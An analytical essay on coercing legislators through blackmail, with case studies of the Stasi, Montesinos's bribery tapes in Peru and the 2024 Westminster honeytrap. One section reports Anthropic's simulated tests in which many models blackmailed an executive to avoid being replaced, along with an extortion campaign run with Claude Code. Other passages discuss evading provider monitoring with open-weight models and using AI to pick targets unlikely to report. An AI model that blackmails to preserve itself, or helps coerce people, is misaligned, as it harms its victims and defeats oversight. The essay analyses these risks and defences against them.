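Suppose exposure would do an official 100 units of harm (H), obeying lowers the risk of exposure by 0.4 (p − q), and meeting each demand does 12 units of harm (D). Obeying then prevents 40 units of expected harm. Meeting three demands does 36 units of harm, so an official who expects three is better off obeying. Meeting four does 48, so an official who expects four is better off refusing the first. A blackmailer who cannot convincingly promise to stop may therefore get nothing.

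Obeying creates a new secret, though, because the official has now voted under threat, which may also be a crime. If that raises H from 100 to 150, continued obedience is worth 60, and the official now has reason to accept four more demands, which would have been too many at the start.

To stop informers from leaving, the Stasi kept what its officers called pledges, such as signed receipts for gifts and reports in the informer's own handwriting. A contributor to Henke and Engelmann remarks that the pledges would have been unnecessary if the informers had acted from pure conviction. When the foreign branch tried to turn an enemy agent, it immediately asked for information it could verify. This tested the agent's honesty and gave the Stasi more to threaten the agent with. On this evidence, compromising material was more useful for keeping people than for recruiting them.

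The numbers leave out anger and exhaustion, and they apply only to an official who decides alone. To keep its staff from facing the Stasi alone, the Catholic Church in East Germany told them to report any approach immediately to their bishop or another cleric, and to tell the Stasi officer they had done so. Once a second person knew, the contact was supposed to end. This seems to have worked fairly well for much of the period, though in the 1980s the Stasi did not always give up. A parliament could easily adopt a similar rule, but reporting an approach is much easier than reporting one's own affair.

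### What AI agents have done so far

Handling a coerced person is mostly conversation, which AI models are good at. They stay patient with difficult people, and one operator can run many of them. Three pieces of evidence from 2025 show the extent of these advantages.

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal set up the campaign and gave Claude standing instructions, but left many decisions to Claude. Claude did much of the breaking in, chose which data to take, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote threatening notes tailored to each victim. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts,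 built a tool to detect similar activity and shared technical details of the attacks with others.

This is the closest known case to AI-run blackmail, and it covers every step from the break-in to the threat. But the criminal wanted only one payment from each organisation, so no one had to keep a victim, such as a hospital manager, obedient for months.

In the same year, Anthropic also ran simulated tests to see whether models would resort to blackmail without being told to. It gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American interests. Each model read in the company's email that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model.

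| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

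The rates are high partly because the researchers had removed the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody senior was reachable in time, and that any successor would do the same. Where other options existed, the models generally chose them. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of them misbehaved. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case outside a simulation. The models tested are now more than a year old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

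The main limitation for the question of handling is that the researchers counted threats and did not study how a threatened person would react. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave the executive seven minutes to decide. The test shows that a model can recognise an affair as leverage and write a threat based on it, but not that it could manage the executive for a year.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams, examines work closer to a handler's. In these frauds, a scammer spends weeks building a relationship with someone online and then draws them into a fake investment. This takes a lot of labour, and criminal gangs use trafficked or coerced workers, housed in compounds, who each keep up dozens of conversations at once. The study tested whether a model could replace these workers in a seven-day controlled experiment. Participants trusted the AI partner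 significantly more than the human one, and the AI's requests had a compliance rate of 46%, against 18% for the human operators.

That result weakens the claim that only people can do this kind of work. But the participants were complying with someone they liked. The Stasi's foreign branch had similar trust from the 7% of its agents who worked for it out of affection, whereas a blackmailer starts with the target's distrust. A week is also short compared with a parliamentary term, and nobody in an experiment risks a career or a prison sentence by doing as asked.

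A group could try to combine friendship with threats, using AI to befriend an official first and threaten them later, or to play a sympathetic go-between. This evidence doesn't show how well that would work. There is no known experiment or case in which an AI managed a coerced official over months. Researchers could not ethically run such an experiment, and a successful case would be secret, so the absence of examples is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

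### Refusals and monitoring

A blackmailer who uses a commercial AI model depends on a company that may be watching. Models normally refuse plainly harmful requests, such as one to keep a member of parliament frightened. But refusals are not reliable, as the 17 victims of the 2025 campaign show. A criminal can also split the work into requests that each look harmless.

The longer a blackmailer uses an AI model to control an official, the greater the risk of exposure. A model can send one threat in a few minutes, but handling an official for a year takes hundreds of exchanges, any of which might lead the company running the model to look at the account. The company may also have records of those exchanges, which investigators could demand. A blackmailer would not long tolerate a human accomplice who stored a complete record of the conspiracy on someone else's computer.

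Open-weight models remove this check, as they do for searching mail. They lag behind the best commercial models, but that may not matter much here, since the romance-scam result suggests that models from before 2026 could already hold a persuasive conversation. Monitoring will therefore stop mostly careless groups.

### One vote, then silence

A blackmailer may not need continuing service, and this is the best reply to the objection as a whole. If a government falls or survives by a handful of votes, or a court decides a disputed election, one act of obedience is enough. The blackmailer can see how the official voted. An official can often satisfy the demand by claiming to be ill on the day, which is easier to explain than a change of mind. Staying silent takes even less effort, since a member who drops a line of questioning has nothing to deliver and no one to meet.

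Illustrative figures can show the advantage of a single vote. Suppose each coerced official has the same chance of going a month without refusing or telling anyone, and each decides independently.

| Chance that one official holds for a month | All six hold for one month | All six hold for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 74% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 94% | 48% |

Even a crude blackmailer has a reasonable chance of keeping six people obedient for a month. Keeping all six obedient for a year is nearly hopeless unless each of them is extremely steady, and a handler's job is to make them steady. Better AI handlers would matter most in the last column, where the evidence about them is thinnest.

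The six officials are still witnesses after the vote. They may stay silent, because telling the truth would mean admitting that they sold the vote. But one who retires, falls out with the others or learns that the police already know has less to lose by talking. So a group that had planned to be finished with them in a month would have to keep handling them for as long as the secret mattered.

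## Peru under Montesinos, who bribed and filmed judges, politicians and broadcasters

In 2000, Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's President Alberto Fujimori, turned the president's minority in Congress into a majority by bribing about a dozen opposition members. By then he also secretly controlled many judges and most of the country's television, although Peru still held elections and opposition parties sat in Congress. Montesinos got his way mainly by paying people, but he also filmed them taking the money.

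Montesinos kept such careful records that researchers could later list how much he paid in bribes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses his receipts, contracts and videotapes from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

### Receipts, contracts and cameras

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 as a political novice, during hyperinflation and a guerrilla war. He made Montesinos his adviser and head of the National Intelligence Service (SIN). The army had expelled Montesinos for selling secret documents to the United States, and he had since worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers.

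In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. He restored elections and a legislature under foreign pressure. *The Permanent Coup* (2005), a history of the regime, describes how his officials then arranged the rules so that opponents could not use these institutions to investigate or challenge the government. They did much of the planning in Montesinos's offices.

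A member of Congress who agreed to change sides signed three papers: a receipt for the money, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a promise "on one's honour" to support it. Mario González Inga's promise, signed on 22 April 2000, committed him to the party for the full five-year term and to taking instructions directly from whoever held the paper. Montesinos secretly checked such signatures against national identity cards, according to an April 2004 draft by McMillan and Zoido. He also filmed people accepting the cash, and told some of them about the filming.

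Montesinos usually paid by the month, so anyone who stopped obeying would lose the next payment. He also let people bargain. One congressman turned down five thousand a month as too little to live on and got twenty thousand. Some recipients also wanted favours, such as help with a court case. A judge on the elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and payment for his daughter's education in the United States, and Montesinos added a first-class plane ticket for her. Montesinos talked constantly of friendship and teamwork, much as a Stasi officer might have with an informer.

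No court would have enforced these deals, but some of the contracts were very formal. The owners of one television channel let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired, in return for $500,000 a month. Their contract included a penalty of 1% a day for late payment, although Montesinos held the only copy.

| Group | Usual price per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 each | under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
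| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | about $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three main recipients | over $3 million |

The total for judges is a guess, because the receipts that McMillan and Zoido obtained add up to about $100,000 a month and the rest is their estimate for 26 other judges who reportedly took bribes of unknown size. For comparison, a member of Congress officially earned about $4,500 a month in 1995, plus the same amount for expenses.

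McMillan and Zoido think television owners' greater wealth only partly explains why Montesinos paid them more than judges. He needed only some of the votes in Congress or on a court, so he could replace a politician who asked for too much with a cheaper one. But he needed every widely watched channel, because a single one outside his control could expose him.

The money came largely from the state. By 2000 the SIN had a secret budget of about $1.5 million a month, and other agencies passed it another $750,000 in unrecorded cash. Montesinos also took money from government contracts and illegal businesses. His bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, put the total coming in that year at $8 million to $9 million a month, which a small private group would struggle to match.

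### Twelve members who changed sides

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Peru's Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. McMillan and Zoido name twelve opposition members who joined it, which brought it to 63. They also name five whom Montesinos recruited as informants and told to stay in their own parties. In total, he recruited 17 of the 69 opposition members.

Calderón Bentin (2018), in *The Politics of Illusion*, gives a higher figure of nineteen members who left their parties for Fujimori's in return for money and favours. The lower count of twelve is easier to check because it comes with names and, in most cases, prices. Nine of the twelve received known monthly payments totalling $180,000. One of the others apparently took no money and wanted only help in the courts.

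Montesinos had reason to buy two more members than he needed, because with exactly 61 votes, any one member could have demanded a higher price by threatening to leave. With 63, the party could lose two and still have its majority.

Montesinos also needed to control only some of the judges. Three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case, and in the lower courts he had some power to choose which judges heard which cases. By 1997 almost three quarters of Peru's judges held provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them. When the American company Newmont was in a dispute over a huge gold mine, one of its vice presidents asked Montesinos to intervene. Another tape shows Montesinos pressing a Supreme Court judge, who complied, and the court ruled for Newmont.

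So controlling a few people can be enough to control an institution, as in the earlier example of a house that splits 255 to 245. But Montesinos needed only ten more votes because Fujimori's party had already won 51 seats in the election. A group that wanted something most of the chamber opposed would have to coerce many more people.

The bought majority was also short-lived, so Peru provides better evidence about how to recruit legislators than about how to keep them. In the previous Congress, elected in 1995, Fujimori's party had won an absolute majority and did not need defectors. González Inga had promised five years of obedience, but the tape that brought down the government came out on 14 September 2000, about seven weeks after the new Congress took office in late July.

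### Why he filmed himself

Montesinos had several reasons for filming his own crimes. One was to keep track of the bribes. In Felch and Montgomery's *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, McMillan points out that a man bribing at least 1,600 people cannot remember every deal. The tapes could also have destroyed President Fujimori, who therefore could not safely dismiss Montesinos.

The tapes' other use was to deter the people Montesinos had bribed from turning against him. He faced an extreme version of the follow-through problem, because carrying out the threat would have meant publishing a film of himself paying a bribe. McMillan and Zoido conclude that he could use this threat only if everything was collapsing anyway. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, describes the tape that brought him down as the first of thousands to become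 public, so he had apparently never released one to make an example of somebody.

When Montesinos did punish a defector, he used the state. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher's television channel began to investigate the SIN and Montesinos's income. The Interior Ministry took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a channel, and a friendly judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. Silencing one channel led to demonstrations in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government, but other owners could see what might happen to them if they refused to cooperate.

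#### Secrets made by bribery

Taking a bribe from Montesinos gave a congressman a secret, so Montesinos did not have to search for one. He had been in the room, so he avoided the problem of false alarms discussed earlier. He also had exclusive control of the evidence for as long as he kept the tape safe. Among the people he bribed, he could in effect raise f, the share with usable material, to 100%.

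Montesinos had to reveal himself to every target and create evidence against himself each time. A group that finds old secrets in stolen mail can stay anonymous, and it can also threaten people who would never take a bribe but have something else to hide.

Montesinos also blackmailed men with films from a brothel where SIN agents had hidden cameras. The men reportedly included military officers. It is hard to know how much the films added to his power over officers, because he also controlled promotions in the armed forces. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy. Most of these men probably owed him their careers, whether or not he had a film of them.

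#### Payment joined to threat

The bribes also gave people a reason to stay. The last section's rule for an official who expects n demands counted only the cost of meeting each one, D. If each demand also brings a payment worth W to the official, obeying pays if

(p − q) × H > n × (D − W)

In the earlier example, obeying prevented 40 units of expected harm to the official and meeting each demand caused 12, so an official who expected four demands did better to refuse. If every demand comes with a payment worth 8 units, the net harm per demand falls to 4, and the official does better to obey even when expecting nine demands. If the payment is worth more than 12, the official does better to obey however many demands there are.

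In that last case, the official would obey even if the threat were empty. Peru is therefore weak evidence that threats alone can control a parliament, because most of the legislators might have obeyed for $20,000 a month without being filmed. The tapes probably did more to keep people quiet, though even without them, a bribed congressman who wanted to expose Montesinos would have had to admit to taking the money.

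People who had taken no bribes were in a much better position. Juan Manuel Guillén, the mayor of Arequipa and an opponent of the regime, had visited Montesinos after being elected. Guillén later announced that there was no doubt a video of their conversation, before anyone could produce it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Fraud, Bribes, Videotapes, Peru Finds Hope in Disclosure*, this worked. He could say that he had gone only to talk, but someone filmed with a briefcase full of dollars could not.

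### How one tape brought down the government

On 14 September 2000, two opposition politicians, Fernando Olivera and Luis Iberico, played a videotape to journalists at a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos in his office with Alberto Kouri, a congressman who had left the main opposition party for Fujimori's. The tape ran for 56 minutes and had poor sound, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Secret video thrusts Peru spy chief into political scandal*. The key exchange was still easy to follow. Kouri complained of his campaign debts, and Montesinos counted out $15,000 in cash and told him to check it.

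A likely source for the tape emerged only after several years. The National Security Archive wrote in 2002 that the source was unknown, and McMillan and Zoido said the same in their April 2004 draft. In the version they published that autumn, they report that Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's bookkeeper and mistress, had taken the tape from his office. They call her a disgruntled insider but don't explain her grievance. Another story, with little to support it, is that army officers stole the tape because they were angry about an arms deal.

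Montesinos had two paid informants in Olivera's small party, but they did not prevent his downfall. One was Guido Pennano, who later admitted meeting him three times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's riveting candid camera of corruption*. Pennano said Montesinos had offered him $350,000 and the economy ministry to join Fujimori's party.

The tape went first to Canal N, a cable news channel that Montesinos had not bribed. He may have ignored the channel because it had only tens of thousands of subscribers, though its owners were also proud of their reputation and might have refused a bribe. Canal N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the street for people who could not afford a subscription.

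Montesinos ordered the owners of the other channels to play the story down. "If I am screwed, then so are all of you," he told them. The tapes were meant for this kind of emergency, but the threat failed, and the other channels began to show the film too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that so many people had already seen it that the owners could not ignore it. Perhaps the owners also doubted that silence would still protect them. If the government fell, investigators would find the tapes anyway and the monthly payments would stop. In the formula, q would rise towards p and W would fall to zero.

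Kouri went on television to say that the money was a personal loan from Montesinos, which probably made more people curious. By 16 September Fujimori had dropped Montesinos, announced the end of the SIN and called new elections, in which he promised not to stand. Montesinos left Peru a week later. Fujimori flew to Asia in November on the pretext of a summit, and on the 19th, 66 days after the press conference, he resigned by fax from Tokyo.

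Montesinos hid for eight months before his capture in Venezuela in June 2001, according to ICIJ's *U.S. Shrugged Off Corruption, Abuse in Service of Drug War*. Peruvian courts convicted him of corruption, abuse of power and other crimes. Fujimori was sentenced to 25 years in 2009, but for two massacres by a military death squad.

The tapes were invaluable to prosecutors in cases against people other than Montesinos. McMillan and Zoido put the number of people facing criminal charges at over 1,400 in their draft and some 1,600 in the published version. Felch and Montgomery quote a journalist's estimate that 1,400 or 1,500 people were implicated, including generals, media owners and electoral officials. These figures predate the end of the main trials, so they don't show how many people went to prison. Some of Montesinos's subordinates testified against him in exchange for shorter sentences.

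Montesinos's tapes could still damage people long after he had lost control of them. At least 2,400 remained in Peru, and for months television showed new ones almost every day. Critics accused the interim government of choosing the ones that would hurt its rivals. Others suspected Montesinos's allies of trying to discredit every candidate in the coming election. Some politicians came under attack just for having met him.

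### Was the archive bound to destroy him?

Peru can look like proof that a blackmailer's archive will eventually destroy its owner. Montesinos survived years of allegations in the independent newspapers by denying them and making accusations of his own, but he could not answer a film of himself counting out money that way. One tape out of thousands was enough to bring him down, and someone he trusted had taken it. He said at his trial that without Kouri's fall, the other events would not have happened.

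But it's also possible that the system was working well and he was unlucky. He had operated from within the state for ten years. McMillan and Zoido point out that corrupt governments elsewhere have survived equally bad leaks. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma controlled politicians, judges and businesspeople by threatening to prosecute them for bribery and tax evasion, using evidence his officials had collected. One of his bodyguards secretly recorded him, and an opposition politician released the recordings in 2000. They include orders to harass opponents and manipulate the presidential vote, and talk of getting rid of a journalist who was later found beheaded. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television and stayed in power.

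Fujimori was more vulnerable by September 2000. Economic growth had averaged 1.2% a year since 1998, compared with 4% for the whole period from 1991. Many people thought he had rigged the election that spring, and six people had died when police put down the protests at his inauguration. In August a Colombian magazine had linked his government to the smuggling of weapons to guerrillas, which damaged relations with the United States. But Calderón Bentin notes that 53% of Peruvians still approved of him, so he might have survived all this if the tape had not appeared.

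It seems most plausible that a damaging leak was likely sooner or later, but that the government's fall was not. Montesinos had filmed many people over several years, and his staff had access to the tapes. One of those tapes brought down the government only with the help of an independent television channel and an angry public. Like most known cases, this one is also subject to selection bias, since an intelligence chief whose staff stayed loyal would not appear in the literature.

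### What cheap discovery would have changed

Montesinos was not held back by difficulty finding secrets. He already tapped the telephones of his enemies and allies, and a wall of screens in his office showed live pictures from the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. He paid less than $300,000 a month for his majority in Congress, out of a monthly income of at least $8 million. If AI had found a secret about every politician he paid for that majority, and he had been able to blackmail them all instead, he would have saved less than 4% of his income. Politicians who had gained from staying with him would also then have had a reason to want him gone.

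AI might have helped Montesinos more in choosing whom to approach. Kouri had debts, and several of the others wanted help with legal cases. A model given the mail and financial records of all 69 opposition members could have listed those most likely to accept an offer and what each might want. Montesinos spent about three weeks negotiating with one congresswoman, who eventually got $50,000 a month. With better information, he might have paid her less or gone to someone else.

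AI that finds secrets easily would make a larger difference to a group without a state behind it. Such a group could not have tapped a whole Congress before, but with AI it might be able to read the members' mail. It still could not promote a general or arrange a verdict, and it probably could not pay 17 politicians every month for years. It would have to rely mostly on threats, which Montesinos never tried to do with Congress.

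#### Could AI replace the bookkeeper?

AI could do much of the office work that gave Montesinos's staff access to his secrets. It could record the payments, index the films and transcribe the phone taps. It could also monitor television broadcasts, which he had people transcribe 24 hours a day to check that station owners were keeping their side of the deal.

To illustrate how much a smaller staff might help, suppose that each person with access to the archive independently has a 2% chance of leaking something in any year.

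| People with access | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |

On these figures, replacing nine of ten people with software makes a leak unlikely instead of probable. AI could also read the remaining staff's messages for signs of disloyalty, and might have warned Montesinos about Pinchi Pinchi. So the objection that accomplices will always talk is weaker than it was in 2000, at least for accomplices who only handle information. Someone would still have to deliver the cash, unless the group paid electronically, which would leave another kind of record.

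A blackmailer would still keep an archive, because making a threat requires proof, but the archive would be easier to steal. Whoever took the Kouri tape had to carry a cassette out of an intelligence headquarters, and it held only one conversation. The same person could now copy thousands of videos onto a USB stick. The thief might not even need to be an insider, since the hacking tools that can break into a parliament's email accounts can also break into a blackmailer's files.

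The officials the group bribed or threatened would also know what it had done to them, however few staff it employed. In their draft, McMillan and Zoido suggest breaking up corrupt networks by offering immunity and cash rewards to insiders who come forward. If AI did the bookkeeping, fewer employees could take up such an offer, so it would have to appeal mainly to the officials.

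## The 2024 attempt on members of the British Parliament

Everyone a blackmailer approaches is a possible witness. In 2023 and 2024, someone using the names Charlie and Abi sent flirtatious messages to about 20 politicians, staff and journalists around the British Parliament. The press called the scheme the Westminster honeytrap, after the practice of using sexual or romantic interest to get compromising material. One MP, William Wragg, did as the sender asked because he feared what the sender had on him. The scheme ran for just over six months and collapsed when a news website compared the recipients' stories.

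### Six months of messages

The BBC's *The Westminster honeytrap mystery is even stranger than we thought* (2024) gives the fullest reconstruction of the attempt. The first known messages were sent on 23 September 2023, the opening day of the Liberal Democrat conference in Bournemouth. A user of Grindr, a gay dating app, asked men there for gossip about MPs and for compromising photos of other people. Grindr normally shows people who are nearby, but this user seemed to be in north London. On WhatsApp he gave his name as Charlie. A few weeks later the same account messaged men at the Labour conference in Liverpool, including an MP.

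In October 2023 Charlie, and then a woman called Abi, began sending people unsolicited WhatsApp messages, claiming to know them. The known messages stopped after two by-elections that month and resumed in February 2024, when most went to politicians and political journalists. At least four people heard from the sender on 11 March alone.

One recipient was the BBC's chief political correspondent, who describes the messages in *How I was targeted in the Westminster honeytrap* (Zeffman, 2024). "Charlie" claimed to have swapped numbers with him after drinks. About 24 hours later, "Abi" claimed to have been an intern at The Times, where Zeffman used to work. He blocked them both and told his manager. The sender's knowledge of Westminster unsettled him.

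Unlike the other targets, Wragg contacted Charlie first. He found Charlie on Grindr one evening in late January when he felt lonely, and they exchanged naked photos within hours. Charlie failed to turn up for a date, apologised, and later gave Wragg two minutes to send the phone numbers of other men who worked in Parliament. Wragg sent about a dozen, he told the BBC in *I felt enormous guilt, says ex-MP in honeytrap scandal* (2024). He also agreed to say, falsely, that Charlie had once been his researcher, which Charlie was telling other targets.

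Wragg said that Charlie never made an explicit threat, but that he "certainly felt a threat" and also wanted to please a man he hoped to date. In April he had told The Times more bluntly that "They had compromising things on me." The Irish Times' *Senior Tory MP admits passing on colleagues’ details in dating app scam* (2024) quotes him as adding that he gave some numbers but not all of them, and told the man to stop.

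Befriending a target and then frightening them can work, at least for a couple of months and a small demand. Wragg had already announced that he would leave Parliament at the next election, so losing his seat can't have been his main fear. His compliance doesn't mean he would have changed a vote, though some MPs might find it easier to miss a vote than to give a stranger their friends' numbers. Long before anyone found out, he was having panic attacks and shouting and crying in front of flatmates, to whom he could not explain what was wrong. A blackmailer who needed him for a whole parliamentary term would have had to manage that distress throughout.

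### How many people, and how many photos

The number of known targets rose for months. According to *Honeypots, Harassment on the Up + Big Tech Bogeyman for Privacy Reform Push* (Uren, 2024), Politico, the news website that broke the story on 2 April 2024, initially counted six men who had received strikingly similar messages. Within days its count was 12, including a serving minister. In November 2024 the police wrote to 18 alleged victims, and the BBC's *Met Police apologises to honeytrap victims over email* put the total at "as many as 20". Wragg's interview that same month refers to dozens. Twenty is probably too low, because some of those who replied to the messages will have been too embarrassed to come forward.

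The Times reported that two MPs had answered the unsolicited messages with explicit photos of themselves. If neither was Wragg, at least three people sent the stranger something compromising.

The BBC knew of nobody whom the sender had specifically blackmailed or told how the photos might be used. Some targets thought the sender just wanted the pictures. The only known demand backed by anything like a threat was the one to Wragg, so the case is good evidence about approaching many people but much weaker evidence about threatening them. None of the accounts mentions AI. The sender got compromising material by asking for it, which is closer to how Montesinos created secrets by paying bribes than to searching through stolen mail.

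### Reports that nobody connected

Some recipients compared messages on the first day. One of the men in Bournemouth asked friends in a bar whether they had also heard from the sender, and they all had. They decided the sender was a journalist looking for gossip, and another man warned a group chat of friends at the conference. Nobody is known to have told the police, and the sender carried on until the following spring.

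Other MPs did go to the police. Two reported unsolicited explicit images to London's Metropolitan Police, in October, November and March, and the force informed parliamentary security. On 19 March Luke Evans, a Conservative MP, complained to Leicestershire police about a picture of a naked woman and told his party's chief whip, who manages its MPs.

By the end of March, two police forces, Parliament's security staff, a party whip and a manager at the BBC each knew part of what had happened. The Met later said it had no indication of how many people were involved. One MP saw no need for a special warning, because MPs get general ones all the time. But the BBC found no evidence that any target after Bournemouth knew there were others before Politico published its story.

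Wragg was on a train when he read the article, and guessed at once that it was about the man he had been talking to. When a Times journalist then approached him, he admitted what he had done. He resigned the party whip, so he no longer sat as a Conservative, and gave up his posts on two committees. Photographers camped outside his parents' house. A few nights later he went to hospital because he was suicidal.

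The police moved faster after Politico's story. By June detectives had statements from everyone they believed the sender had targeted, according to The Record's *Man arrested over 'honey trap' WhatsApp messages sent to British politicians*. Police arrested a man on 26 June, 12 weeks after the story and eight months after the first known report to the Met. The Metropolitan Police's *Man charged following investigation into a series of unsolicited messages* (2025) names him as Oliver Steadman and gives the charges, dated 17 September 2025, as one count of blackmail and five of improper use of a public communications network.

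Steadman had been a Labour councillor in London. *Labour politician charged over 'honey trap' WhatsApp messages sent to MPs* (Martin, 2025) reports that the blackmail charge concerns alleged demands for the phone numbers of up to 12 people, and that four of the other charges concern indecent images allegedly sent to four other men. Steadman denies blackmail. *Ex-Labour councillor denies blackmail plot against Tory MP* (Henrys, 2026) reports that he had not yet entered pleas on the other charges and that his trial would start on 4 October 2027. As of late 2026, no court has decided who sent the messages or whether Wragg was blackmailed. Several MPs at first suspected Russia or China, but the police do not think a foreign state was involved.

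### The odds that somebody reports

Suppose a blackmailer approaches n people and each one independently reports it with probability p. (This p is not the chance of exposure in the earlier formulas.) The chance that nobody reports is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If there are 20 targets and each has a 5% chance of reporting the blackmailer, the chance that at least one reports is 64%. With 100 targets and a 1% chance each, it is 63%. The results are close because the expected number of reports is 1 in both cases. To approach five times as many people at the same risk, a blackmailer needs targets who are about a fifth as likely to report.

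At Westminster a single report was not enough. Somebody had to notice that two complaints were about the same sender, and that takes at least two reports. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

| Targets (n) | Chance that each reports (p) | At least one report | At least two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 26% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 2% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% | 61% |
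| 100 | 1% | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% | 96% |

Two or three MPs are known to have gone to the police before the story broke. The number is uncertain because Evans may also have been the source of the March report to the Met. Out of 20 targets, that makes p 10% to 15%, or 5% to 7.5% if the true number of targets was 40. But these MPs were reporting pictures they had received. Someone who has sent a picture has much more reason to keep quiet, and Wragg, who had sent pictures, told nobody until a journalist asked.

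A group that wants to change a vote may have to threaten many members. If 9% of them obey, as in the first section's example, the group would have to threaten about 67 to expect six to obey. The chance that at least one reports the threat is then 97% if p is 5%, and still 49% if p is 1%.

#### Where the formula goes wrong

Targets don't decide independently whether to report. Members of a parliament use the same bars and group chats, and they share a sense of whether the police can keep a secret. Suppose the mood is equally likely to be trusting or fearful. If it is trusting, each of 20 targets has a 10% chance of reporting, and if it is fearful, nobody reports. Each target's average chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report is 44%, down from 64% if targets decided independently. However, when a report does come in a trusting parliament, more are likely to follow.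 That is roughly what happened after Politico's story, when new targets turned up almost daily.

A report also may not lead investigators to anyone. If only one report in five helps them, a p of 5% is effectively 1%, and the chance of at least one useful report from 20 targets is 18%. The sender in this case used WhatsApp accounts under false names, and the Met made an arrest only months after its first report. A group that needed one vote within a month would have achieved its aim by then. Even a report that identifies nobody can do the group some damage, though, by warning a parliament that one of its votes may not be honest.

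The blackmailer also chooses whom to threaten, and I think this matters more than the other two problems. Suppose a group has material on 200 members, half with a 1% chance of reporting a threat and half with a 9% chance. If it threatens 20 members at random, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If it threatens 20 from the half less likely to report, the chance is 18%.

AI that reads stolen messages cheaply can help blackmailers avoid targets who are likely to report them. A stolen mailbox may show that a member's wife already knows about his affair, or that his oldest friend is a police officer, and a model can find these facts as easily as the affair itself. A group with material on 200 people can also pass over most of them, while a group with material on 25 has less choice. Finding more secrets therefore makes blackmail safer for the group, as long as it doesn't threaten everyone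 it has material on. The Westminster sender chose badly, since several of the targets were political journalists.

A model could also have written a different message for each person, which would have made the pattern harder to see. Politico connected the cases because the texts, which came from two phone numbers under two names, were so alike. The same kind of software could help a security office find such a pattern, though, if the reports were all in one place.

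### Exposing one target to frighten the rest

As argued above, every extra target is a danger to the blackmailer. But exposing one target can also make the threats to the others believable, if they recognise the exposure as a punishment.

If the Westminster sender had published one MP's photo in March 2024, the other targets would have seen only a colleague in an embarrassing scandal, because none of them knew that the same person was messaging them all.

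The blackmailer could tell the other targets without the public ever knowing. A message sent on Monday that correctly predicts a certain minister's affair will be in Thursday's papers is very convincing. But it is also written evidence that ties the sender to another crime, and it lets each target know that there are others.

Suppose the group exposes one of 20 targets in this way, and the share of the other 19 who believe and fear the threat rises from 30% to 40%. If 30% of those comply, the group gains an average of 0.57 more compliant officials. But if knowing about the others also raises p, the chance that each target reports the threat, from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one report goes from 17% to 62%, which makes the exposure a very bad trade for the group. Fear might instead push p down from 5% to 1%, in which case the group gets both more compliance and fewer reports.

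Wragg's case doesn't show which is more likely. His colleagues watched the press and senior ministers turn on him, and some still came forward, but most of those known to have done so had sent nothing and had little to lose. Journalists exposed him, not the sender, so nobody had reason to see the exposure as a punishment. I would guess whether p rises or falls depends mainly on whether targets believe that going to the authorities will protect them.

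### Getting more people to report

A parliament can try to raise p, the chance that any one target reports, and a modest increase can make a large difference. In the table, raising p from 5% to 10% with 20 targets lifts the chance of at least two reports from 26% to 61%.

After Politico's story, Parliament's security department urged people who might be affected to come forward so that they could be protected from blackmail, Martin reported. Evans wanted more and called for a full review of how Parliament investigates incidents that MPs report, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

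The obvious improvement is to have one office receive every report. If reports go to four places that don't share them, and each is equally likely to receive any given report, two reports about the same sender have only a one in four chance of reaching the same place. A party whip seems a particularly poor choice to receive them. A whip's job is to deliver votes, so an MP might reasonably not want one to know about a naked photo.

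The office could also ask for less information. To match two cases, it needs the phone number, the wording and the date, but not the photo or the secret. An MP who only has to forward a message reveals much less than one who has to explain why it was frightening. This would help less with a blackmailer who writes each message afresh, and it can't protect a target whose secret comes out in the investigation.

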